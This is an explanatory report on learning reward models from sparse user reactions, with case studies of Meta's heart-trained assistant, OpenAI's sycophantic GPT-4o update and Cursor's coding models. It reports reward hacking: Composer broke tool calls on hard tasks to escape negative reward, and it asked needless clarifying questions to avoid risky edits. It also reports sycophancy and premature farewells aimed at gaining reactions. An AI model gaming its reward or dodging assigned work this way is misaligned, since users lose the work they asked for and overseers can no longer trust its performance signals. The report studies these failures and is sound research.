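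That result suggests that an answer's text may be a poor guide to whether a particular person wants it, even with negative labels. ImplicitRM has to estimate both preference and propensity from the text alone. The text was a much better guide in the simulated data because the ratings came from fixed scales for qualities such as helpfulness and harm, and the propensity was the same for every wanted answer.

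## Meta's reward model for heart reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot on real positive-only feedback and tested the result on its users. People who chat with its assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to add a heart, though only about 0.1% of messages get one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it to train new versions of the assistant. In the same notation, w = 1 if message x pleases the user, and e(x) is the chance that a pleased user adds a heart.

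### What the score means

Hearts are so rare that a reward model trained on the raw log could be right 99.9% of the time by predicting that no message gets one. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% in their training set of one million. They labeled the other 900,000 messages as 0, which treats the lack of a heart as a negative response.

The reward model is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It reads up to ten turns of conversation and the latest answer, and its score estimates the chance that the answer has a heart. But this is the chance in the training set, where hearts are far more common than in real use. At a rate of one per thousand, 100,000 hearts come from about 100 million messages. Keeping every heart but only 900,000 of the other 99.9 million messages means keeping one in 111 of them. This multiplies the odds of a heart by 111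 for every kind of message:

score/(1 − score) = 111 · q/(1 − q), where q = p(x) · e(x) is the real chance of a heart.

Dividing the odds by 111 reverses the change.

| Score | Odds in the training set | Odds in real use | Real chance of a heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.081 | 7.5% |

The developers can make this correction because they chose the sampling rates. It recovers q, but nobody chose e(x), so, as with copy rates, no known number converts q into p(x).

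If e(x) were the same for every message, this wouldn't affect the ranking. But Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in conversations such as personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and that people often use them to end a chat warmly.

### Three versions of the assistant

The policy was a larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters. Han and colleagues trained it with three reward models, one each for hearts, helpfulness and safety. The last two had been trained on paid annotators' judgments. For each prompt, the policy generated four answers and was then trained on the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

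Meta trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
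| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain in hearts runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and for the larger one from 18.7% to 37.4%. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller one could be.

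Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Percentages are hard to interpret here because the score has no natural zero. At the higher weight, the score dropped by 0.25 points. On the usual scale for reward models trained on pairs of answers, a gap of that size means annotators would prefer the lower-scoring answer about 44% of the time. The loss is noticeable, though most users wouldn't see it in a single conversation.

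### Saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and both said "bye" more often. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the version with the higher weight said goodbye each time. In another conversation, a user greeted the assistant, and the reward model preferred a reply that said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day.

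In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Either users liked them more or pleased users were more likely to react to them. If 60% of ordinary messages please users, then even farewells that pleased everyone would get only 1.67 times as many hearts at the same e(x), so e(x) would have to be higher for farewells too. If only 40% do, liking alone could explain the doubling.

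The assistant's behavior after training is better evidence. Hardly anyone who has just said hello wants a farewell in reply, so p(x) must be low for that reply, yet the reward model scored it highly. The model had evidently learned in part when people react, much as a species map can reflect where observers go. Farewells are like the roadsides in the bird example, except that a policy can produce more farewells.

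The lack of follow-up questions fits this explanation. A user who gets a useful question will probably answer it and leave any heart for the end of the conversation.

The way Han and colleagues combined the rewards may have made the problem worse. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't score the answers that the heart model scored. A needless goodbye could raise the reward for one of those answers without any penalty for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggest that a future version could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

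### How much of the gain is real liking

However, extra goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. If messages containing "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart in the live test, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by about 2%, but hearts rose by 28%. Other kinds of closing message may have contributed, but the most visible change was in tone. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%.

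Users may simply prefer warmer replies. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where warmth is plausibly part of a good answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports experiments that don't depend on who chooses to react. Participants rated flattering, agreeable answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, and put more trust in the AI that gave them. This makes it more believable that users really do like warmth, although agreeing with someone isn't the same as being cheerful.

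Some users also miss warmth when they lose it. Fortune (2026) reported protests against OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o, partly because users found its replacement cold. But only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day, and protesters, like people who leave hearts, are not a random sample of users.

Han and colleagues offer their own evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction. New users who hearted a share of messages 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But this may only show that friendly, enthusiastic people both leave hearts and come back. Even if hearts caused people to return, the live test's increase of 0.028 percentage points in the heart rate would imply only about 0.02% higher odds.

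Both readings are probably partly right. Warmth could raise p(x) because people enjoy it, and e(x) because people tend to respond kindly to a kind message, even when a plainer one would have satisfied them just as well. The farewells are fairly clear evidence of the second effect. Heart counts can't show how much each effect contributed to the change in tone.

Even if users really do prefer warmth, two problems remain. One is that the reward model sometimes penalized correct refusals, because users rarely react well when a chatbot turns down a request. Han and colleagues tried filtering unsafe examples out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward instead. Knowing e(x) wouldn't solve this problem, just as it wouldn't for the malware request in the ImplicitRM tests.

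The other problem is accuracy. People sometimes leave hearts on factual answers they believe are correct, but the reward model was poor at distinguishing correct answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style. Training for warmth can even reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimates that it raised the rate of incorrect answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts, and by 11 points when the user also stated a belief.

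### Why a correlation of 0.95 can't settle the question

Han and colleagues' strongest evidence for the reward model comes from ten earlier versions of the assistant. They used the model to score each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average score with the change in hearts when that version went live. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the margin of error is wide, from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation.

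The trouble is that both numbers measure hearts. The table shows three imaginary versions of an assistant.

| Version | Messages that please users | Pleased users who add a heart | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 0.167% | 0.100% |
| More accurate | 66% | 0.167% | 0.110% |
| More farewells | 57% | 0.211% | 0.120% |

A reward model that predicted these heart-reaction rates perfectly would have a correlation of 1, but it would rank the version with more farewells first, even though that version pleases the fewest users. The correlation would give false reassurance, as happens when ecologists test a map on sightings from the observers who supplied its training data.

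In addition, Han and colleagues had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so those versions had no particular reason to say goodbye too early. The correlation therefore couldn't be used to predict what would happen once a policy began to exploit the score. When they did train for hearts, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The reward model may have started to overestimate hearts, although both predictions are within the live test's margins of error.

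A test on individual messages has a different weakness. Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. But the two messages usually come from different conversations, so a model can do well by detecting affectionate chats or conversations that are ending. To train the policy, the reward model has to identify the best of several answers to the same prompt, all in the same conversation.

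Han and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which annotators had compared pairs of answers. They dropped one answer from each pair, labeled the rest as accepted or rejected, and trained a reward model on them. The model was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the complete pairs. This is encouraging for learning from separate conversations, but a 0 in that dataset marked an answer that an annotator had rejected, while a 0 in the heart data means only that nobody reacted.

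The reward model is still useful for its narrower purpose. Han and colleagues propose using it to stop releases that would reduce heart reactions, together with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They warn that, used alone, the model would give too much weight to a positive tone.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down at OpenAI

OpenAI also had problems with user feedback, even though its feedback included negative ratings. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Small trials with users had gone well, so OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers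 felt that something was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users in the trials were more likely to come back daily, and that OpenAI's own specialists found the new version too eager to keep conversations going. Meta's assistant had the opposite fault, but both became more effusive. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the ratings may not explain all of this.

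Silence stays ambiguous even with a thumbs-down button, because displeased users also differ in how often they react. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) shows that when ratings are sparse, many combinations of answer quality and response rates fit the same counts equally well. Its method narrows these possibilities using rough prior information about how often people press each button. In simulations, this brought estimates of overall quality to within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true value.

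Thumbs can also reward answers that people may later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might distort a user's beliefs or make personal decisions for them. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Here too, users who rate conversations may not be typical of all users.

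### Later attempts

Meta's developers were more cautious with another product, the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, the last of which went live in April 2025. The developers built models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation, but decided that these were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

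Their reasons suggest that the timing of reactions matters. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, so the model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognizing the activity without judging the answer.

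Nie and colleagues kept only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, and used them to help select example answers for training. Their main reward came from annotators who compared answers. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but in live use a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The researchers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. Since annotators supplied most of the main reward, the failure is stronger evidence of the risk of optimizing too hard than of a problem with user reactions.

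Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, trained a model to predict 39 signals, including appreciation, complaints, new insights and whether the user returns within a set number of days (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*). Returning has an advantage over hearts as a signal, because the log records both who returned and who didn't. But it doesn't show whether the chatbot helped them.

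The researchers first tested different rewards on simulated users. Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the gain in predicted retention from a weighted mixture of 26 signals, so a developer who looked only at retention would have seen almost no difference between the two rewards. But when only agreement was rewarded, the simulated users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers attribute to people revealing less rather than feeling better.

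Slingshot then gave about 6,700 real users a chatbot trained on the mixture, and a similar number the existing version, for three weeks. The share of users who came back after a day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who came back after a week rose by 2.6. Appreciation, insight and positive feelings also became more common in users' messages, as did agreement. The company didn't test the agreement-only reward on real users because of the risk to vulnerable people, so it compared the two rewards only in simulation.

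## Cursor's coding models: training on accepted and ignored suggestions

Cursor makes a code editor that suggests changes while people program. It logs every suggestion it shows, including the ones programmers ignore. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The editor was renamed Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

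Cursor's suggestions come from a model called Tab, and programmers accept them by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, so it handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training Tab directly on programmers' responses, without a reward model.

### A reward with a 25% threshold

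Bad suggestions distract people, so Tab has to learn when to suggest nothing. In 2022, GitHub's Copilot used a separate small model to score each situation on 11 features, and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues wanted Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that programmers were unlikely to accept. In their example, the reward is 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer doesn't, and 0 if Tab shows nothing.

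Let q be the chance that the programmer accepts a suggestion. The average reward for showing it is

0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25.

This is positive only if q is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Since showing nothing earns 0, a model that maximizes the reward will show the first and withhold the second. The same method works for any threshold t, with rewards of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

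Training uses a policy gradient method, which makes a choice more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one. The calculation is valid only for choices made by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to users. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and ignore about 49 instead of 70.

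That calculation assumes that programmers gave both models the same number of opportunities to suggest code. An experiment at JetBrains, another maker of code editors, suggests that they may not have. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) tested a model that blocked about 20% of requests for suggestions. The number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, because people changed how they worked and created more opportunities.

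### What a record of displays fixes

If Tab shows a certain kind of suggestion 1,000 times and programmers accept 400, the accept rate is 40%. This rate can be calculated from the log because the log includes the 600 suggestions that weren't accepted. Sightings and a background sample give only relative rates. From them, Tab could learn that one kind of suggestion is accepted twice as often as another, but not whether the rates are 40% and 20% or 20% and 10%. If Tab should show only suggestions with an accept rate above 25%, it should show the better kind in the first case and neither kind in the second.

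Meta also knew which messages its users had seen, so its heart rates were identifiable too. Tab's data has an advantage because programmers normally use a suggestion by accepting it, whereas hearting a message is optional. Programmers probably accept a large share of the suggestions they want, so e(x) should be much closer to 1 than it was for hearts.

But the threshold applies to the accept rate, which is still p(x) · e(x). Suppose programmers accept 80% of the short suggestions they want, but only 40% of the long ones, because long ones take more effort to read. A short suggestion that 35% of programmers want has an accept rate of 28%, so Tab shows it. A long one that 60% want has an accept rate of 24%, so Tab withholds it.

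The log also omits the suggestions that Tab withheld. De Moor and colleagues had to turn off their existing filters to collect training data without this bias, and doing so made the product noticeably worse for users.

### Ignored suggestions that programmers may have wanted

A suggestion can appear on screen without anyone reading it. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) counts "blind rejections", in which the programmer dismisses a suggestion within 0.3 seconds. They made up 8.3% of suggestions when the tool showed each one immediately, 1.1% with a fixed delay, and 0.3% with a delay that adapted to the programmer's responses. Timing alone can therefore change how often people reject suggestions before they've had time to judge them.

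*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) analyzes two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft. Copilot recorded a rejection whenever a programmer kept typing instead of accepting the suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a rejected suggestion may still be useful, for example by reminding the programmer of a function's name.

They also had evidence that acceptance depends heavily on what the programmer is doing. In an earlier study, 21 programmers watched their own sessions and labeled what they were doing at each suggestion, such as thinking about their code or checking documentation. A model that predicted acceptance from the log alone was right 62% of the time. Adding the programmers' labels raised this to 84%. Ordinary logs don't contain such labels, so a model trained on them will treat some of the effect of bad timing as a flaw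 in the suggestion.

JetBrains measures two kinds of rejection separately. Pressing Escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor away counts as an explicit cancellation, while continuing to type counts only as ignoring the suggestion. De Moor and colleagues consider cancellations more likely to indicate frustration, but they label both kinds as negatives when they train their models.

For deciding whether to interrupt someone, a low accept rate matters even if the suggestion was good. Mozannar and colleagues derive the threshold from the time a suggestion costs and saves. Showing it costs the time to read it and any time spent waiting for it. If the programmer accepts, it saves the time to write the code, minus the time to edit the suggestion. It is therefore worth showing only if

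q > (reading time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time).

Suppose a suggestion takes 4 seconds to read and 4 to edit, and writing the code by hand takes 20. If the user doesn't have to wait for the suggestion, the threshold is 4/16, or 25%. For a longer block that takes 10 seconds to read, 10 to edit and 90 to write, it is 12.5%. A single threshold of 25% would hide many long suggestions that save time on average, which may be one reason Cursor's real reward includes size. Mozannar and colleagues couldn't apply the formula directly, because their best model explained only 13% of the variation in reading time.

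### Accepted code that programmers later delete

Programmers also accept code that they later rewrite or delete. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) therefore introduced a "strong acceptance rate", which counts a suggestion only if the user accepts it and then changes less than half of it. By this measure, users accepted 49.1% of suggestions.

GitHub changed Copilot's optimization target for a related reason. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally tried to maximize the acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It now also optimizes for accepted-and-retained characters, which measures how much suggested text stays in the programmer's code. A newer model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

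Accept rate favors short suggestions. If each line of a five-line suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole block has only a 59% chance. Offering just the first line gets a higher accept rate, but the block provides more correct lines per attempt, an average of about three compared with 0.9, even if blocks with any error count as zero.

Mozannar and colleagues found signs of this bias in a model trained to predict acceptance. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each off at every possible point, and checked which fragment the model scored highest. When the model was given at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment was in the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token, which is a word or part of one. The bias did not appear when the model was given only the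 problem description. The training data came entirely from Copilot, so some of the bias may reflect the suggestions Copilot tended to show.

Because it counted characters, an early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning favored long completions too strongly, and the model padded its code with comments. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

Some evidence favors the older metric. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared Copilot logs with a survey of its users and found that acceptance rate tracked their self-reported productivity more closely than did measures of how much accepted code survived. The researchers were surprised, but suggest that a completion, like a chatbot's reply, may be useful as something to respond to and build on. However, programmers can misjudge their own productivity. De Moor and colleagues cite a study of experienced programmers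 in early 2025 who believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

A filter can also raise the accept rate while removing useful suggestions. When JetBrains added a model that filtered out weak suggestions, accept rates rose by 33% to 48% in three programming languages, while the share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%. These decreases were not statistically significant, with at most 151 users in any group, but they are what we would expect if the filter removed some useful suggestions along with the bad ones.

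### Broken tool calls on hard tasks

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Composer makes tool calls, which are structured requests for actions such as reading a file or running a command. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours.

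At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, because those examples never received a negative reward.

Made-up rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure illustrate the incentive. In the simplest policy gradient method, each example changes the model in proportion to its reward, so a discarded example has the same effect as one with a reward of 0.

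| Chance of success | Average reward for trying | Broken call, if discarded | Broken call, if scored as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Composer does better by trying the easy task and breaking the call on the hard one. Many algorithms first subtract an average reward from every example, so discarding an example has the same effect as giving it the average reward. If that average were 0.4, Composer would do better by breaking the call on any task with less than a 70% chance of success.

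Leaving silence out of the training data therefore gives it a value too, which a policy can exploit if it can cause more silence. Suppose a chatbot receives a reward of 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and its developer discards unrated answers. If a frank answer to a sensitive question gets a thumbs-up from 5% of users and a thumbs-down from 10%, its average reward is −0.05. A bland answer that nobody rates is worth 0, so the chatbot learns to give bland answers. Ecologists can discard unusable records with less risk because birds don't change their behavior in response.

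Cursor fixed this by including broken tool calls as negative examples. The penalty has to be large enough, because with the table's values, a penalty of only −0.3 would still make a broken call the better choice on tasks with less than a 35% chance of success.

The same issue comes up with attempts that exceed a length limit. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites mixed results from researchers who left such attempts out of training. One group found that this made answers clearer on shorter problems, while another found that outputs grew too long too quickly, as we would expect if running over the limit isn't penalized. Cursor saw no benefit from leaving overlong attempts out in small trials, so it kept them in.

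Even when broken tool calls count against the model, a single reward for a long task may do little to discourage them because, as Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains, one bad call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. For that version, the developers inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the model's next-word probabilities changed. They then trained the model to produce the new probabilities without the hint.

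### Clarifying questions instead of risky edits

Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by asking a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that nothing in the reward reversed this incentive, and that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the editing rate was stable, but they don't give the new formula.

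This was harder to fix than the broken calls, because a clarifying question is sometimes the right response. If developers penalized every question, Composer would guess at what users meant. Meta's developers had the opposite problem with their AI characters, which learned to ask too few questions. Cursor's tests for Composer 2 cover both kinds of mistake by including ambiguous requests and questions the model should answer without changing the code.

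A reward of 0 for making no suggestion works for Tab because the programmer hasn't asked for anything. But a programmer who gives Composer a task loses time if the model avoids it.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to cheat undetected in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will notice. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That condition is hard to meet, and the reward failed to meet it in both of these episodes. Live training does help developers find such failures quickly, as it did here.

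Cursor also reports a live comparison for Composer 1.5. The measure of agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller changes are.

The first figure is also hard to interpret without the editing rate. Suppose 70 of 100 tasks are easy and 30 are risky, and users keep 90% of edits on the easy tasks and 40% on the risky ones. If the model attempts every task, users keep 75 of 100 edits. If it asks questions on the risky tasks instead of editing, users keep 63 of 70. The share of edits kept rises from 75% to 90%, but 12 fewer users get a working edit.

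Cursor still measures how much of its agents' code remains in users' codebases. Heule and Katz call this the "Keep Rate" in *Continually improving our agent harness*, and Cursor checks it at fixed intervals after each change. Cursor also has a language model read users' replies. A pasted error message counts as a sign of failure, and a request for the next feature counts as a strong sign of success, even if the user says nothing about the last one. Some of those users may have repaired the code themselves before moving on, in which case the Keep Rate should fall.

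## Collecting the missing information for a reward model

Cursor can record which suggestions programmers ignored but usually not why, and more logs of the same kind won't show the reason. To separate what users like from how readily they react, a developer has to collect other data, such as other reactions to compare with the positive ones, direct answers from a random sample of users, or evidence about how each person gives feedback. Companies have tested surveys on recommenders, and researchers have tested models of feedback habits on people who train virtual agents. Nobody appears to have tried comparing positive reactions with a target group of reactions on a chatbot, so the evidence for that method comes from species mapping.

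### Comparing hearts with other reactions

Ecologists who don't know where observers went use records of similar species as the background, which improved maps on average in field tests. A chatbot developer could similarly compare hearted answers with answers that drew any other reaction from the same users in the same interface. If people are more likely to react at the end of a conversation, both kinds of reaction become more common there, so the increase cancels out in the comparison.

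Suppose a chatbot sends 100,000 useful answers and 100,000 farewells. The answers please 60% of users and the farewells 40%. Among users who get an answer, 200 are in the mood to react, compared with 600 among those who get a farewell. Everyone who is pleased and in the mood adds a heart.

| | Useful answers | Farewells | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the mood to react | 200 | 600 | |
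| Hearts | 120 | 240 | 2 to 1 for farewells |
| Surprised faces | 50 | 150 | |
| Hearts per surprised face | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1 for answers |
| Thumbs-up | 60 | 120 | |
| Hearts per thumbs-up | 2.0 | 2.0 | None |

A quarter of the users in the mood to react add a surprised face, whether or not they are pleased, so comparing hearts with surprised faces gives the true ratio of 60% to 40%. Half of the pleased users give a thumbs-up, so thumbs-up depend on liking as well as on mood. Comparing hearts with thumbs-up therefore hides the real preference for useful answers.

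As with the birds, the method overcorrects if people also leave the other reactions more often on answers they like. This will usually happen if all the reactions in the group are positive.

Thumbs-down reactions become more likely as liking falls, which does less harm. In the example, displeased users would leave 80 of them on useful answers and 360 on farewells. Hearts would then make up 60% of the hearts and thumbs-downs on answers and 40% of those on farewells, which are the true values of p(x). This works only if pleased and displeased users are equally ready to react. If displeased users are too polite to give a farewell a thumbs-down, farewells will look better than they are.

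The background should come from the same users because people who only complain would otherwise distort it. For a similar reason, weighting the background toward people who report the species improved the maps in the Czech bird study. The interface matters too. If a heart takes a long press and a thumbs-up takes a single tap, a user's willingness to leave one may be a poor guide to their willingness to leave the other.

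If a kind of answer draws no reactions, the developer can't tell whether users disliked it or just don't usually react to answers of that kind. Fithian and colleagues note the same problem in species maps.

### Asking about 400 random answers

A survey can measure liking directly. Suppose a developer picks 400 answers at random from the much larger daily traffic of the 1,000-answer chatbot and asks each recipient whether the answer did what they needed. If 240 say yes, prevalence, π, is about 60%, with a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points. If users copy 6% of all answers, the average propensity among wanted answers is 0.06/0.60, or 10%, with a range of about 9% to 11% given the survey's margin of error.

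The average propensity alone doesn't correct a ranking, but the same survey can also show how propensity varies. In the earlier example, users copied 10.8% of factual answers and 1.2% of conversational ones. If the survey covers 200 answers of each kind and finds that users want 60% of both, the estimated propensities are 18% and 2%. The margin of error on each 60% is about 7 points, far too small to explain a ninefold gap in copying.

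This approach soon leaves too few responses for each kind of answer. With 20 kinds, each would get 20 responses and a margin of error of about 21 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points for every kind would take nearly 8,000 responses. A developer who can't collect that many has to use the survey results for one kind of answer to help set the correction for another.

### Pooling surveys and sightings of 36 trees

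Ecologists have tested a way to do this. The model of Fithian and colleagues has two equations for each species k:

log(density of the species) = αₖ + βₖ · x

log(chance that someone records an individual) = γₖ + δ · z

Here x stands for conditions that affect the species, such as rainfall, and z for things that affect observers, such as the distance to a road. Sightings depend on the product of the two quantities, so we can't separate αₖ from γₖ using sightings alone.

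Planned surveys can, because they depend only on the top equation. The chance of finding the species in a plot of area A is 1 − exp(−A · density). A program then finds the parameter values that make the surveys and sightings together most probable.

In the model, every parameter except δ can vary by species. This assumes that if observers record one tree species five times as thoroughly near Sydney as in the hills, they do the same for other tree species. Surveys of any species therefore help to estimate δ, and that estimate is used to correct the sightings data for every species. If a species has sightings but no survey data, the model can map its relative density but not estimate its total numbers.

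Without surveys, an ecologist could still include z in the model and try to estimate its effect from the sightings. This is hard in southeastern Australia because most people live near the coast, and the climate also changes with distance from the coast. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.95 between a condition and a source of bias, sightings alone gave a very imprecise estimate of the condition's effect. A small survey supplied nearly all the usable information about that effect, and pooling data from many species gave the best estimate.

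Fithian and colleagues applied the method to 36 species of eucalypts and their relatives. They used data from 32,612 survey sites and an average of 764 sightings per species. Surveyors had found four of the species at fewer than 20 sites, so the surveys alone provided little information about those. The model estimated that people had recorded about 3 in every 1,000 trees near Sydney and 3 in every 10 million in the most rugged inland areas, a 10,000-fold difference.

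To test the models, they divided the land into rectangles of about 31 by 37 kilometers, kept whole rectangles out of training, and scored each model on the survey sites in those rectangles. The table averages their published AUCs for 23 species, with 1,000 survey sites available for the species under study.

| Training data | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Surveys of the species | 0.881 |
| Surveys and sightings of the species | 0.891 |
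| Surveys and sightings of all 36 species | 0.905 |
| Sightings only, with a target-group background | 0.896 |

The pooled model came within 0.01 of the best method for every species but one. For the tree *Eucalyptus punctata*, the pooled model ranked sites as well with no surveys of that species as with all of them, while uncorrected sightings did very badly. The target-group method did surprisingly well without any survey data, which is encouraging for developers who can't run a survey.

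The shared δ was only roughly right. Even after the correction, *E. punctata* had too many records near the coast, perhaps because so many come from around Sydney. Pooling still improved its map. Observers also put more effort into rare species, so γₖ needed to vary between species.

A chatbot developer could treat topics as the species and let z describe the device, the length of the answer and its place in the conversation. Suppose a survey finds that users want 60% of coding answers on both computers and phones, but copy 12% of them on computers and 3% on phones. Computer users are then four times as likely as phone users to copy a coding answer they want. Suppose users also copy 2% of travel answers on computers and 1% on phones. If the same factor applies, phone users want travel answers twice as often as computer users do, although the raw copy rates suggest the reverse. This estimate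 doesn't require a survey of travel answers, but it is wrong if the device affects copying differently for travel tips than for code, for example if people copy travel tips mostly on phones.

Gelfand and Shirota (2019), in *Preferential sampling for presence/absence data and for fusion of presence/absence data*, object to this general kind of pooling. They argue that the two kinds of data don't share a definition of "probability of presence". A surveyor records whether a species is present at a fixed place, whereas a sighting is a point at a random place, and a density of points isn't a probability. They propose linking the two kinds of data through a shared underlying process, which can also account for surveyors choosing promising sites.

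A similar objection applies to chatbots, because the survey question has to measure the same w that leads to copying. A user might truthfully say that a joke did what they needed but have no reason to copy it. The model can handle this as a low e(x). But if people copy a paragraph because it is useful and answer the survey according to whether the chatbot was pleasant, the ratio of the two rates has no clear meaning.

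### When only satisfied users answer

Surveys can also miss things. Fithian and colleagues note that surveyors distort a map if they overlook more trees in dense forest than elsewhere. Chatbot surveys can produce a similar distortion because most people ignore them.

In 2020, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google reported in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that users of a large recommender answered about 2% of satisfaction surveys, and that more satisfied users answered more often. At that rate, a developer would have to show 20,000 surveys to get 400 responses. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied, and that 2.5% of satisfied users and 1.25% of the others respond. The developer gets 300 yeses and 100 noes, and estimates π at 75%. The usual margin of error is 4 points, but the estimate is 15 points too high.

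Christakopoulou and colleagues trained one network to predict both whether a user would respond and how satisfied the user was. They then applied inverse-propensity weighting with clipping, using the predicted response rate as the propensity. This reduced errors for groups that rarely respond without increasing them for other groups. In a live test, recommendations based on the new predictions led to fewer unsatisfying experiences, especially among people who seldom answer surveys.

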